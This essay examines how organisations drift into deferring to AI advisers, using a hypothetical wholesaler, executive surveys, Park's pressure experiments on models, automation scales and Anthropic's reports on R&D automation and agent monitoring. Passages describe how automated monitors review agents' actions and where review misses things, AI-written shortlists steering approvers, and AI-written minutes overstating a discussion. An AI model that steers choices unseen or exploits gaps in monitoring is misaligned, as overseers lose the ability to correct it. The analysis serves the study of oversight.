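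Once the shareholders have adjusted the board, the chief executive brings the board every problem she fails to solve. The AI system's answers then don't determine any decisions, but the board has still lost nearly half its power to dismiss her, simply because she could have asked for those answers. An auditor who looked only for decisions that followed AI recommendations would miss this loss. That power has passed to the chief executive, and whether it passes on to the AI system depends on how she uses the system.

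The model assumes that the board knows more than the AI system. As κ approaches the board's 60%, the best level of π falls to zero, and above 60% the chief executive has no reason to consult the directors. The model also assumes that shareholders can fine-tune a board's independence, which real shareholders can do only roughly, if at all. Nobody has tested its predictions against data on real boards. Each board can judge for itself whether asking for help looks like weakness, which is the model's central assumption. A board that suspects the problem could compare this year's agenda with one from before the chief executive had an AI adviser, and count how many items in each arrived as open questions and how many as finished recommendations.

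### Approval without understanding

Even a board that hears about everything may approve decisions it doesn't understand. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) sets out a theory of how this happens when everyone does their job competently. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation.

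Each step loses a few of the conditions attached to the conclusion. In Hill's example, the analysis first finds, with moderate confidence, that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. By the end, it "identifies Option A as optimal". Hill calls this loss qualification attrition. It creates a formation–authorisation gap, the difference between the grounds a sound decision needs and the grounds that the person approving it can see, understand and challenge.

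Small losses at each step add up quickly. If each of four steps preserves a given warning 80% of the time, the warning reaches the executive only 41% of the time. No single step looks careless, so reviewing the steps one by one wouldn't reveal the problem.

Organisations lost warnings in this way long before AI. Hill argues that AI can make this worse by adding steps, speeding them up and producing text that seems complete. A one-page summary can keep every important condition that a long report buries, so length isn't the issue. An AI system that can explain itself doesn't help much if a later summary leaves the explanation out. Hill doesn't expect executives to inspect every output. They can exercise authority earlier by setting limits on what a system may do, provided they understand those limits when they set them.

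Researchers have yet to test Hill's prediction that a larger gap will lead to more badly supported decisions even when the underlying analysis is equally good. But the mechanism is easy to look for in a single case. An investigator can list the conditions in the original analysis and ask the person who approved the decision what would make her reverse it. If the supplier in Hill's example had gone bankrupt and she didn't know that this mattered, the condition was lost before it reached her.

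The gap becomes harder to see when an AI adviser writes the reasons as well as the recommendation. A manager who has to write a paragraph justifying a price rise may discover halfway through that she can't. If the adviser writes the paragraph for her, she won't discover this. One sign of this is that managers who used to argue in different ways begin to give reasons in the same style.

### The rising cost of leaving

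An organisation might accept all this if it could easily stop using the adviser. Stopping tends to get harder because other things come to depend on the adviser. The wholesaler's warehouse software starts to read prices from the system, customers get used to daily changes, and the only record of why a discount exists is in the supplier's format. Each connection is sensible when somebody makes it, but nobody assesses their combined effect.

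This argument is economic, not experimental. As the cost of leaving rises, the board has to tolerate larger mistakes and the firm loses bargaining power. A supplier that knows the firm can't afford to leave can raise its prices or change the model. An excellent adviser can also lock a firm in, because people are willing to build more work on better advice.

The contract is a poor guide to how hard it would be for the wholesaler to stop using the system. It may require only a month's notice, even if replacing the system would take a year and need the help of the two analysts who have left. An auditor can ask for an estimate of the time and money needed to replace the system, including the cost of rehiring, and compare it with the previous year's estimate. If no one has made an estimate, the firm doesn't know whether it can still stop using the system.

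### What executives report about themselves

Surveys suggest that some senior people already follow AI advice. For the most quoted one, Confluent, which sells software for moving data in real time, surveyed 200 chief executives and other top managers in the UK. According to Systems Digest's *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI*, 62% said they used AI to make most of their decisions, 46% said they relied on it more than on colleagues' advice, and 70% said they second-guessed their own judgement when AI disagreed.

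These figures are weak evidence of control. Confluent's *Quick Thinking 2.0*, the company's own page about the report, says only that 62% "use AI to make their decisions", not that they use it for most of them. That could include a director who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The same page reports that 59% still frequently rely on gut instinct. With 200 respondents, chance alone could shift the 62% by about seven points in either direction. The survey also supports its sponsor's business, since 91% said they would feel more confident using AI if it had real-time data.

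Charter, a media and research company that covers work, ran a larger survey of 5,002 American office workers in August 2026. ПРАЙМ's *Axios* (2026), a Russian news agency's account of the results, reports that 32.8% of senior leaders trusted AI more than their own judgement, as did 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of other staff. Sabah's *Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?*, a Turkish newspaper's account, says this was about critical decisions, which the Russian account doesn't mention. The sample included 503 leaders and 2,952 other staff, so the gap between these two groups is far too large to be chance. But everyone surveyed already used AI at work, so the results exclude people who avoid it. Charter also asked only about trust, and didn't check whether leaders followed AI in important decisions.

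Other surveys find the same difference between senior and junior people. Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don’t* (2026) cites WalkMe's finding that 61% of executives but only 9% of workers trusted AI for complex, business-critical decisions. WalkMe sells software to help companies adopt new technology. Deloitte (2025) found corporate and more senior employees about twice as trusting of generative AI as others. The percentages vary with the question, but the direction is consistent enough to believe.

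There are two plausible reasons why leaders trust AI more than their staff do. Brian Elliott, one of Charter's researchers, points to pressure on leaders to answer many questions quickly, which AI lets them do confidently without knowing all the details. That pressure could cause an organisation to drift from consulting AI to following it. But leaders also tend to ask broad questions, which AI may answer well, while their staff see it fail on the particular cases they know best. In that case, both groups might be judging AI correctly for their own work. Either way, the people with the most formal authority are the readiest to defer to AI, and colleagues who have noticed its mistakes may be too junior to stop them.

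### The case that organisations will keep control

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best general argument against expecting much drift. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings, jobs and habits around it. They expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations can change, however fast the technology improves, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

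Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of an AI system without approving every output. Organisations can audit the system, monitor it, limit what it can access and build in automatic stops. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Companies will pay for this oversight, they argue, because a system that nobody can control is usually a bad product.

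Some of the evidence supports them. In a survey of 603 business and technology leaders, Lichtenberg (2025) found that only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents to run their core processes. HFS Research (2026) found AI operating with high autonomy in critical workflows at just 7% of large companies. CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI* describes a survey in which 72% of workers said they would follow a co-worker's judgement over AI's.

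People can also ignore good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. If the doctors had deferred to the model, they would have done much better. Hill cites work by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. But he also cites experiments by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

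The claim about slow adoption has held up less well. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees and finds that the share who use AI frequently grew from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% by early 2026. Among senior leaders, the share was above 40%. Since 2024, most of the growth has come from occasional users becoming frequent ones. This pattern would appear in the early stages of drift, but it also appears with any tool people find useful. Ferreira and Li cite an international survey in which AI adoption by top executives rose by more than half in 2025.

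The low figures for autonomy are also less reassuring than they seem, because they count only systems that companies know they have allowed to act alone. The wholesaler would answer truthfully that its AI system only makes suggestions and that a manager approves every price. A survey about autonomy would therefore miss a company that had drifted into following its system without deciding to. Distrust of algorithms gives limited protection too, because in Dietvorst's experiments it arose after people saw an algorithm make mistakes, and an organisation that has stopped checking sees very few.

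Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they say that control is available to organisations that want it. Whether organisations use it depends on how quickly failure hurts them. A company whose driverless car hits someone learns about it that day, as does the public, so it has a strong reason to invest in supervision. But if an AI adviser slowly raises the wrong prices or shortlists the wrong suppliers, the company may never connect the damage with the advice. In the Boston Consulting Group poll, only one company in ten had a plan for dealing with lost skills, and one in three had never discussed them.

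## Mapping which parts of a decision the AI performs

An AI adviser rarely takes over a whole decision at once. At the wholesaler, it first suggested prices and later chose which prices the manager would read, while she still signed the list. An investigator can find out how far this has gone by breaking decisions into parts and recording who performs each one. This requires interviews and documents, but not access to the AI system's internals.

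### Drawing the map

The investigator starts by listing consequential decisions, meaning those where a mistake would be expensive, hard to undo or harmful to people outside the organisation. Small decisions also count if there are enough of them, as with the wholesaler's 40,000 prices. Most entries will come from board minutes and the rules on who may approve what. These records will leave out choices that nobody thinks of as decisions, such as letting a contract renew, so the investigator should also ask where the money went last year and what people complained about. Ten or fifteen decisions are enough for a first map.

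She then divides each decision into seven stages:

1. noticing that there is something to decide
2. gathering the facts
3. framing the options
4. recommending one of them
5. approving it
6. carrying it out
7. judging the result

For each stage, she records who performs it and who could perform it instead. She should follow one recent case from start to finish, because people asked how a decision normally works tend to describe the written procedure. The employers in the Information Commissioner's study of recruitment software had told managers to review every score, so a map based on their instructions would have shown reviews that never took place. In the "instead" column, she should enter a person's name and the date they last did the work, or "nobody" if there is no such person.

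Where AI performs a stage, the map should also show who can change how it does so. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, distinguishes three levels. The vendor sets the AI system's values during training, the buyer writes the instructions and designs the workflow, and the buyer's staff phrase the questions. The buyer can adjust the last two levels but not the first. An entry hides this difference if it reads only "AI" or omits AI features in ordinary software, such as a search tool that ranks documents or an email program that summarises them.

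### A new maker of copper pipe

Suppose the wholesaler has just replaced the firm that makes its copper pipe. The investigator follows the decision through the files and talks to everyone involved.

| Stage | What happened | Who did it | Who could do it instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The stock system flagged late deliveries from the old maker | AI | The warehouse supervisor, who kept a delivery log until last year |
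| Gathering facts | The AI adviser collected prices, accounts and delivery records for sixty makers | AI | Either buyer, in about three weeks |
| Framing options | The AI adviser cut the sixty to three | AI | One buyer, who last drew up a shortlist in 2023 |
| Recommending | The AI adviser put one maker first and wrote a page of reasons | AI | Either buyer |
| Approving | The head of buying signed | A person | The finance director |
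| Carrying out | A buyer negotiated the contract, and software places the orders | Both | Either buyer, by telephone |
| Judging the result | The AI adviser writes a monthly report on the new maker | AI | Nobody, since the warehouse stopped logging deliveries |

AI performs five of the seven stages and shares a sixth. The stages aren't equally important and some are easy to take back, so this count is of limited use. The last row matters more, because the system that recommended the new maker also reports on whether the recommendation worked. If it left pipe quality out of its recommendation, it will probably leave it out of its reports too. A simple remedy is for the supervisor to go back to logging deliveries, which would give the firm its own evidence for the first and last stages.

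The map starts from decisions that somebody made, so it misses cases where the stock system never flagged a problem and no decision followed. The investigator can partly make up for this by comparing this year's decisions with those of three years ago and asking about any that have disappeared. For example, the buyers may have reviewed the valve contract every spring until the software stopped reminding them.

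A second map a year later will show which entries have changed. For each change, the investigator can look for meeting minutes or a memo recording the decision to make it. If such a record exists, the organisation delegated the stage, but if the stage moved from people to AI and no one can say who agreed to that, the change happened by drift.

### What a shortlist can settle

The third stage usually deserves the closest attention, because the later stages work only with the options it produces. Political scientists have long treated control of the agenda as a form of power, and with a shortlist we can calculate how much power it gives. Suppose the head of buying could rank all sixty makers and always picks her favourite from the three she sees. Whoever draws up the list can get her to pick the maker she ranks 30th by listing it with two she likes even less. This works for every maker except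 her bottom two, so the person or system that writes the list can bring about 58 of the 60 possible results, even though she chooses freely every time.

She can defend herself by sending back poor lists. If she refuses every list that doesn't include one of her top twenty makers, the result can only be one of those twenty. But to do this she has to know about makers that aren't on the list, and she used the AI adviser mainly to avoid having to find out about them.

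This can happen without anyone intending it. A system that consistently gives some considerations more weight than others will produce lists that favour them, and the buyer may not know which considerations those are. Park, a researcher at the Bank for International Settlements, tested whether commercial AI systems have such leanings and whether a customer can change them. He calls the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce its "behavioural feasible set". He focused mainly on the effect of alignment training, in which AI companies adjust a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm before they sell it.

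For his first experiment he wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible answers. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. Halting fits the values that AI companies train for, and continuing serves a legitimate business aim. He put each dilemma to the models in neutral terms and then under three kinds of pressure: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. He collected 50 answers to each version of each dilemma, or 4,000 per model. He counted a reversal when a model that had preferred the cautious option in neutral terms chose the other option more than half the time under pressure.

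| Model | Dilemmas in which it first preferred the cautious option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two versions of Llama, an openly available model from Meta, share an architecture, so the difference between them comes from training. Among the commercial models, GPT reversed 78% of the time in dilemmas about harm to third parties, and Claude 11%. Neither ever reversed on physical safety or honesty.

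Park explains the pattern with a budget, κ, for how far a system's choices can move from their neutral starting point. If the system at first prefers an option with probability p, the smallest budget that could bring it to an even split is

κ = ½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

This is 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when p is 99% and 2.76 when p is 99.9%. A system that starts 99.9% certain therefore needs a shift more than five times as large as one that starts 90% certain. Nobody outside the AI company can observe the budget, but the formula predicts where reversals should be rare. At least one kind of pressure reversed the trained Llama's answer in two of the four dilemmas with the lowest thresholds, but no kind of pressure did so in any of the nine with the highest.

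Before buying an AI system, an organisation can ask it a routine question fifty times in neutral terms. If the answer is the same every time, the organisation shouldn't count on changing it by explaining its circumstances.

Park's results need careful reading. He used small models that are no longer current, and he deliberately kept the prompts short, so a company that gave a detailed and truthful reason might have had more success. The untrained Llama was close to indifferent to begin with, so a reversal was easy to produce and not very meaningful. Some of the rigidity is plainly welcome, since a good factory manager would also refuse to ship suspect food to satisfy impatient shareholders. But her employer interviewed her before hiring her and can ask her where she draws the line, whereas a company that buys an AI system has to find out by testing it, and the answer may change with the next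 version.

The second experiment is closer to the pipe decision. Park gave both versions of Llama eight decisions, one of them about sourcing supplies, and asked them to rank the claims of shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its 400 rankings and customers first in 8%. After training, the figures were 28% and 42%. The training made the rankings only slightly more balanced. Their average distance from equal weights fell from 0.316 to 0.300, on a measure where giving the same ranking every time would score 0.4.

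Neither order of priorities is wrong, but they would lead to different shortlists. A system that puts shareholders first might offer the head of buying the three cheapest makers, and one that puts customers first might offer the three most reliable. She would study the list, pick the best and sign, and she could honestly say that the choice was hers. Park argues for this last step but did not test it on managers, and he asked for rankings of interests, not of firms. The wholesaler could check its own case by giving the AI adviser the same sixty makers twice, with instructions to favour price the first time and reliability the second. If the same three names come back, the instructions are not changing the shortlist as the buyers think.

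Park also suggests why AI might end up framing the most contentious choices. When departments disagree about safety and speed, or about whose budget to cut, it is convenient to let a system produce an answer that seems technical, because this ends the dispute without anyone having to win it. He argues that over time an organisation could hand over more and more of these disputes and lose the ability to settle them itself. He has no data on this, but an investigator can look for it by asking which decisions used to cause arguments and no longer do.

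### From recommendation to default

A change in paperwork can also give a recommendation more authority. In the wholesaler's first year with the AI adviser, the head of buying explained her choice the same way whichever maker she picked. Then the finance department required anyone who chose a maker other than the recommended one to write down the reasons and get a second signature. The department wanted to stop buyers from favouring their friends, which is a real problem in purchasing, and nobody meant to hand decisions to the software.

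But the rule made disagreeing more work than agreeing. Suppose she thinks that the second maker on the list would save £400 a year. Writing the reasons would take two hours, and she needs those hours for a negotiation worth £2,000. She accepts the recommendation, and on those figures she is right to. She also knows that if her own choice failed, there would be a document with her name on it. Over a year she drops every small disagreement and keeps a few large ones. Her formal authority hasn't changed, but the AI adviser now decides every case where the difference isn't worth two hours of her time.

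*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) argues more generally that machine output can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, even if the machine doesn't understand the role people have given it. The investigator should therefore look at the rules as well as the system. In the approval row of the map, she can add what happens if the approver does nothing, and how burdensome it is for the approver to agree and to disagree. The finance department could keep its protection against favouritism by asking for two sentences of reasons whether the approver agrees or disagrees.

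### Scales of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed ten levels of automation to grade how work is divided between a person and a computer. At the lowest level, the person does everything until handing the job to the computer to carry out. At the highest, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone about it.

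Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a revised version in 2000. In it, the computer narrows the choice to a few options at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person objects in time. The finance department's rule moved the pipe decision part of the way from level 4 to level 6, although the head of buying still had to sign. The 2000 paper also argued that a system can automate four functions to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Stage mapping uses the same idea, because a single number for the whole job would hide the differences between them.

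Two newer scales were designed for AI. The Human Agency Scale, which Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2025, runs from H1, where AI does a task alone, through equal partnership at H3, to H5, where the task depends on continuous human involvement. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much involvement they wanted and AI experts how much the task required, so a rating may not describe current practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person in the loop. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

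| Scale | What it grades | The pipe decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels (1978, revised 2000) | How a person and a computer share the choice of an action | Level 4 or 5 |
| Four functions (2000) | The same, for each function separately | High for acquiring and analysing information, lower for deciding and acting |
| Human Agency Scale (2025) | How much human involvement a task needs, or workers want | Depends on what the buyers and experts answer |
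| Epoch AI's AL0 to AL5 | How much of the task AI completes, and under how much direction | Probably AL4 |

Epoch AI's scale includes a human supervisor at AL4 but has no separate grade for one who approves the AI's work without checking it. The pipe decision would therefore stay at AL4 whether the head of buying examined the shortlist for a week or signed it after a glance. The scale also takes the task as given, so it doesn't cover the choice, made before the first prompt, to respond to late deliveries by changing makers instead of holding more stock.

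### Companies that measure their own automation

AI developers have published more measurements of this kind than other organisations have. They use their own products heavily, and they want to know how close AI is to building its successor. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was at AL5. So Claude did large parts of about two thirds of the work under close human direction.

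To produce these figures, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale. Records are a better basis than people's impressions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. But a Slack message is an incomplete record. If an engineer writes that Claude fixed the data loader, a reader can't tell whether she spent a minute or an afternoon directing it.

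Claude was also, in effect, evaluating its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. A model might credit itself with too much of the work or miss human help that left no trace. People could check for this by rating a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

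The speed of the rise also needs caution. The index counts how much work falls on each side of a line between "collaborates" and "leads". If much of the work was just below that line in February, a modest improvement would have moved much of it above the line by August. The rise probably reflects a real change in the work, but not necessarily a twenty-six-fold one.

Anthropic's monitoring figures cover a different stage, the checking of agents' actions. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about 21,000 of a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second automated system read the transcripts afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and escalated about 50 a week to people.

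Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts in a thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about one in every one to two million through this review. Engineers also read what their own agents produce. Still, the review resembles the wholesaler's pricing desk, where the manager reads only the prices that the system marks as unusual. Its value depends on whether the automated review picks the right 50 transcripts. If staff also read a random sample each week, they would learn how often the automated review misses something serious.

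### Claude's choice of the next step

An earlier Anthropic publication, *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), bears more directly on the question of who decides. It describes a test of research judgement based on sessions in which Anthropic's researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%.

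These figures do not show that Claude chooses research steps better than Anthropic's staff, because the company, as it acknowledges, deliberately picked moments when the human choice had turned out badly. A fair comparison would also include moments when researchers chose well. With only 129 cases, chance could shift each result by about eight points, and the judge came from the same family of models as those being tested. The trend across models is more informative than the scores themselves, because every model faced the same moments.

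In another project that Anthropic describes, the division between stages is unusually clear. People chose the problem and wrote the rules for scoring it, while a group of Claude agents proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The problem was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

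A map of the stages would show people performing the first stage and part of the last, and Claude performing nearly everything in between. Anthropic describes the same division in general terms. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals.

The map would also show how many rows at Anthropic depend on one family of models. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes before they are merged, and Claude judges whether coding sessions succeeded. Anthropic calculated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But if the writer and reviewer share a blind spot, a second check of the same kind won't reveal it.

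### What other companies and outsiders report

OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), published the same month as Anthropic's index. It said that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says "people still set our research priorities". Tom's Hardware reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it.

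These figures can't be ranked because Anthropic's index covers R&D tasks, Google's percentage covers lines of code, and OpenAI's claim concerns what a system can do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, called Anthropic's June publication a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system that improves itself. He is right about what the coding figures measure, although Anthropic said in the same publication that people still choose the goals.

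A commenter on the Redwood Research blog raises a subtler objection, that having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a company's staff complete 100 tasks a month and AI leads none of them. The company then assigns AI agents 35 small repairs that nobody would otherwise have made. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but people still lead the original 100. Some of this has happened at Anthropic, where Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. AI's share can therefore grow because people are losing work to it or because the company is doing more work.

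The newest evidence from outside the companies is a review that METR published in November 2026, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and let it interview staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, and the blogger thezvi gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, with AI's own contribution to research probably responsible for most of the increase. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders.

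This review is stronger evidence than the index because METR reached its own conclusions and looked at results rather than shares of work. But it is hard to check, because Anthropic redacted much of the report, including the analysis of what might slow progress. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

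### Who sets the direction

All these measurements help show how much of the work AI does, but they are much less useful for showing who decides what the work is for, partly because setting direction is a small share of the work. Anthropic describes it as a single-digit percentage. Suppose it is 5%, and that Claude took over all of it in one summer. An index of AI's share of the work would rise by at most five points, about as much as Anthropic's rose in an average month between February and August, so a fundamental change in who directs the company would look like ordinary growth.

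The share of work an organisation gives to AI doesn't by itself determine who is in control. A research group could leave 95% of its work to AI and remain firmly in charge if its members chose the problems, knew what a good answer would look like and could tell when they didn't have one. An insurance company that used AI for only 5% of its work might have less control if that 5% consisted of deciding which claims its investigators saw.

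*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would address the question more directly, including how researchers spend their time, how well people can oversee the work, and how often AI systems subvert it. Time is a useful clue because if senior researchers spend fewer hours each month deciding what to investigate, either they have become quicker at it or something else is doing it for them.

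An investigator can also map how a company chooses its direction, as she would any other decision. She could take the last ten changes to its research priorities and find out, for each, who first noticed the opportunity, who wrote the paper that set out the alternatives, and what that paper left out. If she is told that people set the priorities, she learns only who approved them. This would be true of a research director who picks next quarter's projects from a list of promising results that Claude compiled, yet the director is in the same position as the head of buying with her three makers of copper pipe.

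## Why approval records do not show who decides

Organisations usually cite approval records, such as signatures, votes and logs of accepted recommendations, to show that people direct their work. These records look the same whether a manager agrees with an AI adviser or defers to it, because she accepts its recommendation either way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people use AI advice, treats cases where a person's initial choice matches the advice as unusable, because the final choice does not show whether the person relied on it.

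### One agreement rate, three explanations

Suppose the wholesaler's pricing manager charges the recommended price for 96 parts in every hundred. That is her agreement rate, A. On a fraction ε of the prices, she follows the recommendation without judging it, and all of these match. She sets the remaining prices herself, and with probability p she arrives at the recommended price anyway. So

A = ε + (1 − ε)p

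Here ε is the influence coefficient at one moment, ignoring how it grows or fades. Very different values of ε and p produce the same 96%:

| Share of prices on which she defers (ε) | Chance that she would choose the recommended price alone (p) | Agreement rate (A) | Prices that differ from what she would have charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 96% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 96% | 6% |
| 0.92 | 0.50 | 96% | 46% |

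In the first case, the adviser tells an expert what she already knows. In the last, it changes nearly half the price list.

Rearranging the formula gives ε = (A − p)/(1 − p), so an investigator who knew p could work out ε. But p describes what the manager would have done without the advice, and an approval record doesn't show that. A rough estimate of p isn't good enough. If the true p is 0.90 and the investigator's estimate is off by three points, she will calculate an ε of 0.43 or 0.69 instead of 0.60.

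The formula also assumes that the manager is equally likely to defer on every price. Suppose she approves the 60% of prices that are routine without judging them, though she would have set the same prices herself. She judges the rest and matches the adviser on 90% of those. Her agreement rate is again 96%, but p is also 96%, so the formula gives an ε of zero even though she deferred on most of the prices. When deference varies between cases, the formula measures only how often she defers where she would have chosen differently. That is more urgent to know, but the formula misses a habit of deferring that has not yet changed any prices.

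Experiments suggest that deference varies. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People's own judgement differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. These figures imply an agreement rate of about 76% but an ε of only about 0.29, because most of the agreement would have happened anyway. The proportions could be quite different for a manager who has used the same adviser for two years.

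*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how likely people are to follow a recommendation from how well they distinguish the situations they face. An agreement rate combines the two. For example, a doctor who accepts 90% of recommendations could be rejecting the worst 10% or a random 10%.

### Why people inside the organisation may not notice

When nobody knows p, good results can hide the drift. Suppose the wholesaler's profit margin rises from 11% to 13% in the adviser's first two years. The firm's auditors spend their time on departments that are losing money, so they don't examine the pricing desk. The higher margin is some evidence that the prices were good, but it isn't evidence of who set them. The directors have little reason to ask who did until the prices go wrong, and by then the analysts may have left.

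The change can also happen without any step large enough to need approval. Suppose the board must approve any change in pricing practice that affects more than a tenth of revenue. The manager stops reading prices under £2, then under £5, £10 and £20. Each change affects another 7% of revenue, so she never has to ask the board, but by the end she no longer reads the prices that account for 28% of revenue. Asking a person to approve each step may not help. Oberman points out that an adviser gains more approval by building reliance, so approval becomes a weaker safeguard as reliance grows.

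An investigator could ask people what influenced them, but they may not know. The head of buying might say she chose a pipe maker for its delivery record. She may believe this, even though she chose it because the AI adviser listed it first and supplied the argument about deliveries. She can't go back and make the choice without having read the adviser's recommendations.

Even a careful measurement of p goes out of date. Suppose that in the first year the manager would have chosen the recommended price by herself for 70% of parts. With an agreement rate of 96%, ε is 0.87. Over the next two years she gets used to the adviser's steep mark-ups on small orders and comes to think them fair. She would now choose the recommended price by herself for 90% of parts, so with the same agreement rate ε falls to 0.60. It falls because the adviser has changed her idea of a fair price, not because she has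 become more independent. If she had instead forgotten how to price valves, and her own prices matched the recommendations only half the time, ε would have risen to 0.92 without any change in how she treated the advice.

An investigator should say which baseline she is using. The prices the analysts wrote down in the first few months show what the firm wanted then, but costs and competitors have changed since. The manager's prices today reflect current conditions, but they also reflect two years of reading the adviser's suggestions.

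Sometimes the AI system also writes the record. Suppose the buying team spends four minutes on the choice of pipe maker, mostly complaining about a late lorry. The AI system that takes the minutes wrote the briefing too, so it records that the team "considered price, reliability and financial strength". Someone mentioned each of these, so the minutes aren't exactly false, but an auditor would imagine a much fuller discussion. A participant's rough notes would be better evidence.

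Managers who notice the change may have reasons not to report it. If the head of buying said that the software chose the suppliers, her employer might ask what it was paying her for. The employer benefits from her silence too, because admitting that a decision about a person is automated can create legal duties to explain it and to provide human intervention. Companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate how much their products do. An investigator should ask what each person would lose by describing the arrangement differently.

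### What 1.5 million conversations show

A transcript of a person's conversation with an AI system contains much more than an approval record does, including what the person asked and how they reacted to the answer. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

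The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above conservation. Or she might keep her beliefs and values but, short of time, submit an AI-written public comment that doesn't express them.

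Transcripts seldom show people's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated each relevant conversation from none to severe for its potential to distort beliefs, value judgements and actions. For actions, occasionally asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe.

| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
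|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, and likewise actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
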